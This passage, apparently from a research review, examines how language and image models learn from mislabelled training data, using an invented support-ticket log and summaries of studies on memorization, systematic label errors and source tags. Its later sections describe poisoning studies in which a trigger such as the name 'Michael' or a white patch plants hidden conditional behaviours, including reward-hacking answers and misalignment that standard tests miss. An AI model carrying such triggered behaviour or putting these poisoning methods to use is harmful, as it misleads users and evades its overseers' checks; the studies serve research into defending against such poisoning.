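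Han and colleagues checked the theory on 100 artificial examples with 2,000 dimensions and a flip rate of 10%. Both stages appeared, although the number of dimensions was well below n² = 10,000. They also trained a standard image network on photographs of aeroplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. The network's agreement with the wrong labels first dropped and then climbed to 100%. A method that marks the pixels behind each prediction highlighted wings and car outlines early in training and scattered bits of background later.

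### Rare cases and the value of memorization

In both of these models, memorization is a late side effect that a better procedure would avoid. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learning often requires it, because real data contain many rare kinds of example. A model may be unable to work out the right answer for a rare kind until it has trained on an example of that kind, and if there is only one, fitting it means memorizing it.

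Some of the shop's one-off tickets describe problems that turn up about once in 10,000 tickets, so their answers will be useful again, while others describe problems that will never recur, and memorizing those is useless. A single ticket isn't enough to tell which kind it is, so a model that doesn't memorize one-off tickets will also miss the useful ones.

Feldman makes the cost exact. For correctly labelled data,

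expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once among n examples:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a kind, and E averages over the possible frequencies. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each one that the model fails to fit costs about 0.47/n in accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a model that only guesses on these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%.

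The argument extends to wrong labels. A model should fit a one-off example as long as its given label is more likely to be right than any other, though not fitting it adds less error when that lead is smaller. If 6% of replies are wrong, a one-off reply has a 0.94 probability of being right, so its lead is at least 0.88 and the model does best to learn it. Some of the replies it learns will be wrong. The lead is probably smaller in practice, because agents make more mistakes on unusual questions. When a slip occurs in a common kind of ticket, the model can learn the right answer from the other replies. Feldman notes that memorizing such a slip is unnecessary and can do harm.

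He also assumes that a model's answer on one example carries over to others of the same rare kind, because memorizing the example would otherwise be useless. Under that assumption, a memorized mistake about a rare problem also carries over, so the next customer with that problem gets the wrong answer even if they describe it in different words.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They measured the influence of a training example on a separate test example, which is the same difference as in Feldman's memorization score but computed for the model's answer on the test example. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks that had trained on a given image with those that had not. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. They then looked for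 pairs in which the network memorized the training image and that image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most of the test images in these pairs depended on a single training image.

Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the test images paired with them fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorizing these training images helped with a few similar test images and hardly affected the rest.

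Part of this effect comes from how people collected the data. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of these were only similar. Feldman and Zhang also kept only pairs with the same label, because they were looking for benefits. Their count therefore doesn't measure how often a memorized wrong label makes the model misclassify a similar test image, although the same influence score could be used to measure this.

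*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory beyond single cases, suggesting that memorized rare examples help models handle new combinations of familiar parts. A memorized mistake might also carry over to new combinations, for instance when a customer raises a rare problem together with a common one.

### When fitting noise does little harm

In benign overfitting, a model fits every wrong label and still predicts almost as well as possible on new inputs. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, explains this by separating what a model stores from what it expresses. A model stores a wrong label if someone could recover that label from the trained model. It expresses the label if the label changes its predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou compares this to students who memorize an answer key with typos. All can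 recite the key, but one answers new questions by understanding the subject, while another copies the closest entry, including any typo.

He measures expression by imagining many training runs, each on a fresh sample of data, and computing the entropy of the predictions at one new input. If every run gives the same prediction, the entropy is zero, and the particular errors in each sample do not affect the prediction at that input.

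In his main example, five methods fit 4,096 training examples with an average noise rate of 15%. All five store the same amount of label noise, about 2,437 bits. New examples have equally noisy labels, so no method can have an error rate below 15% on them. A lookup table that falls back on a majority vote for unfamiliar inputs exceeds that minimum by 0.1 percentage points, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, exceeds it by 0.5. A program that copies the label of the nearest training example exceeds it by 12.5 points. Researchers call this last result tempered overfitting, meaning that the added error is limited but does not disappear with more data. The digit networks of Baygorrea and Gomes behaved much like this at the higher noise rates, while the small transformers that memorized wrong sums came close to the benign case.

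The best-understood case in which fitting noise does little harm is linear regression with many more weights than examples. Many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest weights can spread the noise over many directions in which typical inputs hardly vary. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that replacing one training example can then change the fitted model noticeably, but mostly where the change contributes little to average error, much as learning an isolated fact would.

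These results hold only under demanding conditions. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all results of this kind for neural networks require many more dimensions than training examples. Kondo's *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) shows that adding a constant term to a linear classifier introduces further conditions, which are strictest when labels are noisy. No theorem establishes which case a fine-tuned support model falls into.

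Benign overfitting also does not protect against errors that favor one label. Suppose agents approve 30% of the claims they should refuse, but never refuse a valid one. A claim with probability η of being valid is then logged as approved with probability η + 0.3(1 − η), which exceeds one half when η is above about 0.29. By Nikolaou's formula for such noise, even an ideal learner trained on this log will approve any claim with more than a 29% chance of being valid. The model becomes too lenient on all doubtful claims, including new ones, even though most labels for invalid claims are correct. Averaging many models would not help, because they would all make the same mistake.

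### Which assumptions hold for support logs

The theory predicts that a model will learn correct patterns first only where correct answers form a majority within each kind of ticket. They do for the password tickets but not for the refunds. When a rare problem appears in only one ticket, the log contains a single reply to it, so what the model learns depends on whether that reply happens to be correct.

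Liu and colleagues and Han and colleagues both assume training from random weights, which isn't true of fine-tuning. In the password example, if the pretrained model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the 97 correct tickets push that probability up with a total force of 9.7, and the three slips push it down with a force of 2.7. If the model starts at 0.99, the forces are 0.97 and 2.97, so the slips dominate from the first step. They pull the probability down toward 0.97, which leaves the right answer far ahead. If a pretrained model already gives the right answer a very high probability, there may be no early phase of improvement, and training on the log may at first lower that probability slightly.

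Some evidence suggests that pretrained models also learn correct patterns before they memorize errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes earlier experiments in which Tänzer and colleagues used noisy labels to fine-tune BERT, an early pretrained language model, to find names in text. They observed a fitting phase, then a settling phase, and only then memorization. The paper also reports that Kim and colleagues tested methods that train only a small set of weights, and found them generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. They attribute this to the methods' limited capacity to memorize. Both results come from high noise rates or simple labelling tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about long replies.

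The assumption most directly relevant to dispositions is that errors are independent. This is reasonable for the 300 scattered slips but false for the refund and warranty errors. It can also fail within a single reply, where an early mistake may make everything after it wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites work by Havrilla and Iyer in which language models tolerated many local mistakes, such as a single miscalculation, but were highly sensitive to even a few errors that corrupted all later steps.

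The wrong examples in the models of Liu and colleagues and of Han and colleagues have no common feature, as in the experiments with random labels, so these theories do not allow for a disposition. Real mistakes may share a feature, such as the curt style of a hurried agent or, in the 100 warranty errors, a sign-off. Such mistakes would push the weights in a common direction, just as correct examples do, and a model trained on them could learn to make them whenever the feature appears.

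## Experiments with errors that follow a rule

Human mistakes often have a cause that is visible in the input. A worker who labels a blurred truck "car" will probably do the same with the next blurred truck. A network trained on both pictures can learn this mistake the same way it learns a correct pattern, and then repeat it on new pictures.

### Human errors on photographs

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, with three workers labelling each photograph. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. They also built a deliberately bad set, "Worst", which used a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers had given one, so that 40% of its labels were wrong.

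For comparison, they generated artificial errors with the same confusion rates between classes. If workers had labeled a certain share of trucks "car", the same share had that label in the artificial set, but those trucks were chosen at random. The two sets therefore differed only in which pictures had the wrong labels. The workers' errors clustered on particular kinds of picture within a class, far more than chance would explain.

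This made the human errors more harmful than artificial ones. A standard network reached 77.7% accuracy after training on the Worst labels and about 86.7% after training on the matching artificial labels. With the majority-vote labels, the gap was 4.4 points. The network also fitted human errors more easily than artificial ones at the same noise rate. Wei and colleagues attribute this to workers making their mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

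The Worst set probably exaggerates the effect, because its selection rule favours pictures that confuse people. On CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each picture and 40% of the labels were wrong, the gap was only 1.2 points. Some of those errors were also debatable. Workers often chose "man" for pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which were officially labelled "flatfish".

### Errors in text

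Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, found a similar contrast in text. When they gave random wrong labels to 70% of a set of news items in four topics, close to the theoretical limit of 75% for four classes, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%. They then used news texts in Hausa, a West African language, with labels from simple keyword rules. One rule identified texts about Africa from a list of African countries and their capitals. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels.

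A model can learn such a rule directly from the words. If the rule labels a football article "Africa" because it mentions Nigeria, the word "Nigeria" predicts that wrong label just as it predicts the correct label in other articles. The losses were consistent with this. With random errors, the loss on wrong labels was still clearly higher than the loss on correct ones when training stopped. The two overlapped much more with the keyword rules, so BERT was fitting both at similar rates. However, the Hausa set had 2,045 training texts and the English one had 108,000, so the kind of error may not fully explain the difference.

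*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) removed that weakness by using the same sentences throughout. The task was to mark the names of people, places and organizations in news articles. The study compared six sets of real labelling errors, from experts, crowd workers, automatic rules and a language model, with artificial errors that had similar confusion rates. The experts' original labels had a noise rate of 5.5%, close to the invented shop's 6%. Training on them lowered the model's score from 94.0 to 89.8 out of 100, while artificial errors at a similar rate lowered it only to 93.7. Across the six sets, real errors lowered the score by an average of 2.5 points more than artificial ones. For one set, built from a combination of automatic rules, the artificial errors lowered it by 2.8 points more than the real ones.

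The order of learning differed too. With artificial errors, the model learned the correct pattern before memorizing the wrong labels, whereas with real errors it began to fit the wrong labels immediately, without a separate early-learning phase. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same difference with a smaller model and with one that started from random weights.

They also measured how far the errors spread. After training on the experts' labels, the model did badly on names mislabelled in the training data. But it did about as well on names absent from the training data as on names labelled correctly there. The same was true at a noise rate of 15%. So the mistakes were confined to particular names, and the model did not get worse at the task in general. When more than 30% of the labels were wrong, the model also did worse on new names.

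### Why some realistic errors do less harm

Two other experiments found that realistic errors can be less harmful than random ones. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced up to 80% of the training pictures in two datasets with mislabelled pictures from Google image search. On photographs of 196 car models, networks trained from random weights reached an average best accuracy of 77.7% with the web errors and 53.8% with random ones. On pictures of everyday objects, the figures were 64.9% and 58.3%, but this gap disappeared when the networks had already trained on a large clean dataset.

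With web errors, accuracy also fell much less after its peak. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have learned the correct patterns first. However, the fall would also be small if fitting the errors did little damage, so this is weak evidence about the order of learning.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *NoisywikiHow*, reported similar results for text. Their model read one step from a how-to article and chose the article's goal from 158 categories. To imitate human error, they replaced some steps with similar ones from other categories. For example, "Rinse off the paste using warm water", from an article about lightening skin, appeared under hair colouring. These errors reduced the model's accuracy less than random errors at the same rate. But they were harder to identify by their loss than random errors, because the model's losses on correct and incorrect examples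 overlapped closely.

The disagreement may arise because the wrong examples in both experiments came largely from outside the tested categories. A picture of an unlisted car labelled as a listed model does not teach a network to confuse two listed models. The workers who labelled trucks as cars, however, did teach a network to confuse two tested categories. A predictable error therefore does the most harm when it teaches the model to confuse a wrong answer with the right one on inputs it will later receive.

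*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for support tickets. Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya, a model that reads a message and picks an option such as a department or a topic, on 2,818 messages written by a language model. With clean labels, Laya chose correctly 86.9% of the time. Random errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, and random errors in 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. When the wrong label in that 20% was always the option Laya most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

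This happened even though 80% of the labels were still correct, partly because some messages could belong to either of two topics. Suppose one kind of message is about logging in 55% of the time and about passwords 45% of the time. If a fifth of login labels change to "password", and a fifth of password labels change to some third topic, these messages will be labelled "password" 47% of the time and "login" only 44%. If the same number of errors is spread evenly over the other eleven topics, "login" stays ahead by 45% to 37%. Consistent with this, the first decisions to go wrong were those about which the clean model had been least confident.

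Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once. They also used test messages to find the most confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. They did not try sending errors to a fixed but unrelated option, so their results cannot separate the effect of consistency from that of similarity.

### One correct solution and one wrong one

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, controlled the structure of the errors more closely. In the main experiments, Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 math problems with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

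In the first version, the errors were random, so a line that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11. In the second version, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common in both versions, so frequency could not distinguish them.

Krestnikov measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for the correct solution and all the wrong ones:

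share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, an average of 12 per problem for random errors and one for the false rule. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct solution a share of exactly 50%, no matter how many wrong solutions divide the other half. A share above 50% means that the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency in the data would explain.

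Earlier research usually compared the correct solution with one wrong solution and counted how often the correct one was more probable. This pairwise test overstates a preference for truth. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest equally among 12 wrong ones, each wrong solution gets about 0.04. The correct one is then more probable in every comparison, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data.

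The results for four model sizes show how large the difference can be. The sizes are in millions of parameters, another word for weights.

| Model size | Share against random errors | Pairs won against one random error | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12M | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26M | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86M | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

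At 86M parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was 9 points above the 50% baseline, compared with 37 points above in the pairwise test. A second set of problems, in which each text gave either a correct or a wrong solution, produced a nearly identical share of 59.4%.

Small models leave some probability on wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low shares do not mean that they favoured wrong solutions. In a related test, a 3.5M model trained only on correct solutions had a share of 64.1%, when it should have been close to 100%.

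The correct solution had no advantage over the false rule at any model size. The figures are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share at 86M was 49.3%. The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. At 86M, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, and those trained with the false rule solved 35.5%.

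Krestnikov also ran a test on ordinary prose, changing names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture gave the true version more probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

### Claims that did not hold up

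An earlier version of the paper argued that a model favours the correct solutions because one compact set of rules explains them, and that it should therefore favour them by a wider margin when the false system is more complicated. Krestnikov has withdrawn this claim after measuring the share.

The main evidence for it had come from adding false rules. The correct solution won 47% of pairs when each type of problem had one false rule, and 79% when it had two, with one chosen at random for each problem. But the correct solution's share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule had only split the probability of the wrong solutions between two versions.

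In another experiment, the false rule added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication, and the size of the table was increased from one number to 64. In the 86M-parameter model, the correct solution's lead over the one wrong solution in the training data grew as the table got larger, but its share against all the wrong solutions the rule could produce fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The latest version of the paper drops the claims that consistent errors do better than correct answers and that models of every size favour the truth over random errors.

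This experiment also produced the one exception among the single-rule errors. When the table held only one number, the false rule was "multiply, then add the same number every time". The correct solution kept an advantage over it at every size, with a share of 55.6% at 86M, so even a fully consistent false rule does not always match the true one. Krestnikov's only explanation is that this rule changed just the first multiplication and left the later steps correct.

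### Rules that a model can learn

A mistake can follow a rule that is too complicated for the model to find. Krestnikov tested this by varying the rule for picking each wrong answer in the training data from a fixed list. In the easiest condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice. Harder conditions added two or three such digits. In the hardest, the choice depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned this rule. A comparison condition picked the wrong answer at random.

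On new problems, the share of a model with 474 million parameters followed how easy the selector was to learn:

| How the data selected the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| Sum of all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |

The contrast between random errors and the one-digit selector held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, with shares of 56.6% for random errors and 43.7% for the selector. An error that follows a rule the model cannot learn therefore behaves like a random one. In a support log, this could apply to mistakes that depend on a complicated combination of circumstances, such as a particular product, payment method and delivery country.

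In the one-digit result, the model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer the rule selected, about 65% to 35% when only those two are compared. The share fell below 50% because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers on the list. Krestnikov could not tell from the saved results whether the model had moved toward the false rule or had only become less sure of the correct multiplication.

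These models trained for less than half a pass over 500,000 texts, so most examples appeared at most once in training. A model can therefore learn this kind of rule without repeated exposure to the examples that contain it.

### When the false rule is in the majority

Krestnikov also varied how often the false rule appeared, using the smallest model. When false solutions made up 60% of the data, the model gave them more probability than the correct ones in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs when false solutions made up 70% of the data, and to 90% when they made up 80%. Each problem had only one false solution, so these pairwise results are not inflated. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would favour the false solution in every pair once it was in the majority. The observed figures are lower, probably because such a small model learns imperfectly.

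Random errors have a much weaker effect, even when they outnumber the correct solutions. In a test at 86M with four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution kept a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% it would have had if the shares had matched the training frequencies.

The shop's refund tickets resemble the false-rule condition. The old 30-day limit appears in 67% of them, between the 60% and 70% conditions, where the false rule won about three quarters or more of the pairs. The majority-counting argument also predicts that the old limit will win.

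The exact figures may not hold in other settings. Most of the evidence comes from formal mathematics, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards. The models also started from random weights, with no earlier training to favor true solutions. A pretrained model that can already expand a(b + c) correctly to ab + ac might be less likely to learn a false version of the rule. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained larger language models on labels from smaller ones, found that the strongest models copied their supervisors' mistakes less than weaker models did.

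A pretrained model has little advantage over a model trained from scratch in learning the refund limit, because only the shop's own documents can show what the limit is.

### A false rule is neither an isolated fact nor a disposition

The old refund limit fits neither category. It is a learned false rule, meaning an error that extends to new inputs of the kind the rule covers and stops there. In tests, it would look different from both:

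| What the model has learned | Trained tickets with wrong replies | New refund tickets | New tickets on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated facts | Repeats the wrong replies | Usually correct | Usually correct |
| A false refund rule | Says 30 days | Says 30 days | Unaffected |
| Carelessness | More mistakes of various kinds | More mistakes of various kinds | More mistakes of various kinds |

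The 100 refund tickets with correct replies can also be used to test whether a model has memorized each reply separately or learned the old limit as a rule. A model that has memorized the replies will output "14 days" on those tickets and "30 days" on the other 200, while one that has learned the rule will tend to output "30 days" on all 300. This test works only if nothing in the tickets reveals which limit the agent used. If the tickets are dated, for example, the model could learn to give the old answer for old dates and the new one for recent dates, much as Krestnikov's models used a digit. It could use an agent's sign-off in the same way.

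The wrong answers also help distinguish a false rule from carelessness. A false rule produces the same mistake repeatedly, so an evaluator who asks about refunds in 50 different ways should keep getting the answer "30 days." Carelessness would produce varied mistakes, such as a wrong limit in one reply and a missing return address in another.

Customers ask about exchanges and cancellations in language very similar to refund requests, so a model might give the 30-day limit for those too, especially if the log contains few correct answers about them. Adding more correct answers should narrow the false rule. None of the rule experiments tested whether mistakes increased outside the task that contained the errors. The closest evidence is the name-marking experiment, where mistakes at noise rates of 5.5% and 15% were confined to the mislabelled names.

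## Experiments with errors from a recognisable source

In the invented log, one agent wrote all 100 of the wrong warranty replies and ended every message with the same sign-off. The sign-off predicts the mistake, much as a single digit determined the wrong answers in Krestnikov's experiments. A model trained on this log might learn a conditional habit, one that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Like a disposition, such a habit could affect answers on many subjects, but a test without the cue would miss it.

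### Identifying the writer

Language models can use information about who wrote a training example. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, fine-tuned BERT on each of three datasets of language questions written by crowd workers, with and without a code identifying each example's writer. The code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on science questions and from 82.9% to 84.5% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could be chance.

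BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone, without the code. When Geva and colleagues trained it to do this, it achieved F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive writers of the common-sense questions. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 1.) On the sentence task, which had 380 writers, it scored below 0.5.

Because the models relied on familiar writers, their accuracy on the science questions was 12 to 23 points lower when the test questions came from writers absent from the training data. The researchers then moved 10% to 30% of the questions by one of the most productive writers into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's science and common-sense questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the lower accuracy was not simply due to harder questions.

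These writers were not making mistakes, and they wrote the text that the model read. In a support log, the customer writes much of that text. But a long thread also contains the agent's earlier messages, whose wording may identify the agent even without a sign-off.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model can also learn to take in more from one source than another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with invented aliases for famous people. A definition might state that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and a separate training example might pair the question of what xyz did with the answer "queen". Every definition began with one of two random strings, or tags, one for definitions that always agreed with the answers and the other for definitions that never did.

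In a second round of training, the model received definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear. The training loss was almost the same for both tags, so the difference did not come from how well the model had fitted the definitions.

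Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. A tag that was right only half of the time had no influence, and this influence grew as the tags became more reliable. When they were right 95% of the time, the tag affected what the model learned more than whether the definition agreed with the questions. A tag can therefore influence learning without being perfectly reliable. It remains unexplained why, when the researchers asked the model directly for the person behind an alias, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable one. All of these experiments used artificial data.

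Later work found that marking where text comes from also helps in pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training text was junk, and adding a special token at the start of every useful passage greatly increased how much knowledge the model stored. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with the web address of each document needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels gave no noticeable gain.

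But a written warning about a source may have little effect. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that described an invented event and repeatedly warned that it was false. According to the abstract, a large model's average rate of answering as if such claims were true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. A news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, adds that the effect persisted when the documents were presented as coming from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. In the alias experiments, by contrast, other training examples contradicted the unreliable source. For the shop, this suggests that colleagues' correct replies would do more to limit the agent's errors than a note in the log saying that the agent is often wrong.

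A model can also apply a habit it learned for marked text to new content. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents that treated a false fact as true, with the fact placed in a tag before each document. They then filled the tag with false facts that the model had never trained on. Before training, the model acted on such a fact without citing the tag in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned to act on facts in the tag generally, in addition to learning the particular facts it was trained on.

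### When correct examples strengthen the effect of wrong ones

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a set of bad examples can have little effect alone and a strong one after correct examples are added. They call the bad examples poisoned. Each has a trigger, a feature that the correct, or clean, examples lack. Their three main tests of visible errors or unwanted answers gave these results:

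| Test | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poisoned examples only | Clean examples added | Clean examples added, no trigger in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | White patch | Reading 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |
| Bird names (Qwen3-8B) | The name Michael | Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking (Qwen3-8B) | An instruction about passing a grading script | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

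The digit test is the closest to ordinary label noise. Clarke and colleagues first trained a small network to read MNIST digits correctly. They then fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and 2,000 digits from the classes 5, 6, 8 and 9. Each of the 500 had a white patch in the bottom right corner and the wrong label 7, while the 2,000 were labelled correctly. The percentages in the table come from tests on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which were never mislabelled in training.

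Without clean examples, the network mostly learned to classify any digit from 0 to 4 as 7, because every such digit in the training data had that label. It classified 83.5% of these digits as 7 even when they had no patch. The researchers then added 9,000 digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels and no patch, which left the patch as the only feature that still predicted the label 7. The network then learned to classify digits with the patch as 7, including digits above 4.

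In the second test, the bad answers were out of date. In 600 examples, someone called Michael asks for a bird and receives an obsolete name from an 1838 bird book, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". In 20,000 clean examples, James or Alice makes a similar request and receives a name from the same book that is still in use. The researchers then asked the model about subjects such as immigration, banking and new inventions. When the question came from Michael, the model often answered in a 19th-century persona, a consistent character that a language model can adopt. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, did so in 77.3% of its answers.

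The persona rates are probably overestimates. An automated judge scored the answers, and when a person checked 220 that it had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The rest mostly contained scattered old-fashioned details. But these details, like the coherent personas, appeared only when the prompt included the name Michael.

The third test concerned reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule literally while missing its purpose. One task asked for a definition and promised a higher score for a higher share of technical keywords, and the training answer was little more than a list of keywords. The poisoned examples began with an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples had an ordinary instruction to be helpful, followed by honest attempts at similar tasks.

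The training set always had 970 examples, so adding clean ones meant removing poisoned ones. With all 970 poisoned, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the grading instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. With only 194 poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. One of the worst answers said that a swallowed button battery was safe. The effect partly carried over to a similar instruction that was not in the training data, where the rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% before training. The researchers reported each run's highest rate across its five passes, which slightly raises the trained models' figures.

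### What the effect requires

Clarke and colleagues ran the test with the most thorough controls, using a harmless trait. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from a copy without the instruction, the trained model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. The transfer relies on a hidden similarity between copies of one model, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about errors by people, but the controls still help explain how the trigger works.

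Removing the trigger names from all the examples reduced German answers to zero in all nine settings, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%.

The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 led to German answers 18.0% of the time by the end of training. This minimum seems to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect appeared only when batches were large enough to contain roughly one poisoned list on average. With 1,500, it still appeared when batches averaged about half a poisoned list.

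Extra training does not explain the results. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, it gave no German answers. With 100,000 different poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4.0%. The digit test used a fixed number of steps, so the network trained on each poisoned digit about 38 times without the clean digits and about 8 times with them.

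The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. Adding 9,000 more correct digits from the classes 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%. General instructions had no effect in the German test and almost none in the bird test. They had some effect in the reward-hacking test, where one common instruction dataset raised the rate to 9.7%.

Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time after only one pass over 50,000 poisoned lists and a million clean ones. A support model trained for only one or two passes could therefore still learn a conditional habit.

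Models can learn from some bad data without clean examples for contrast. Gemma-3-4b-it began to learn the German habit from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them. Fine-tuning only on openly risky financial advice also made Qwen3-8B misaligned. Adding a trigger to the bad advice and mixing in ordinary examples confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise found that after bad data is diluted with benign data, a model can show no misalignment on standard tests but still be misaligned when the prompt contains cues from training.

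### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on ridge regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features and penalizes large weights. The two features in their model are the training task, such as naming a bird, and the trigger.

Let T be the part of the unwanted behaviour that the regression assigns to the task, and G the part that it assigns to the trigger. A poisoned example has both features and shows the full behaviour, which counts as 1. A clean example has only the task and shows none of it. The regression chooses T and G to minimise

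n_p × (1 − T − G)² + q × n_c × T² + a × T² + c × G²

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The last two terms are the penalty. They have the same effect as adding a examples with only the task and c examples with only the trigger, none of which shows the behaviour.

The main assumption is that a is much smaller than c. A name or a small patch is a faint feature compared with the whole task, so it needs a larger weight to produce the same change, and a larger weight costs more. Setting the slopes for T and G to zero gives

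G = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

T = G × c/(a + q × n_c)

Take 100 poisoned examples, a = 1, c = 30 and clean examples that match perfectly (q = 1):

| Clean examples | Assigned to the task (T) | Assigned to the trigger (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 99 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 299 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Without clean examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could explain the behaviour. The task is the preferred explanation because it incurs a smaller penalty. Each clean example has the task without the behaviour, which makes that explanation fit less well. The test questions contain the trigger but not the training task, so only G affects the answers. G rises from 0.03 to 0.71 as clean examples are added, although the poisoned examples stay the same.

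The formula also matches two of the controls. When the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), G stays at 0.03 no matter how much is added. With only 10 poisoned examples, G cannot exceed 0.25 even with unlimited clean data, compared with 0.77 for 100.

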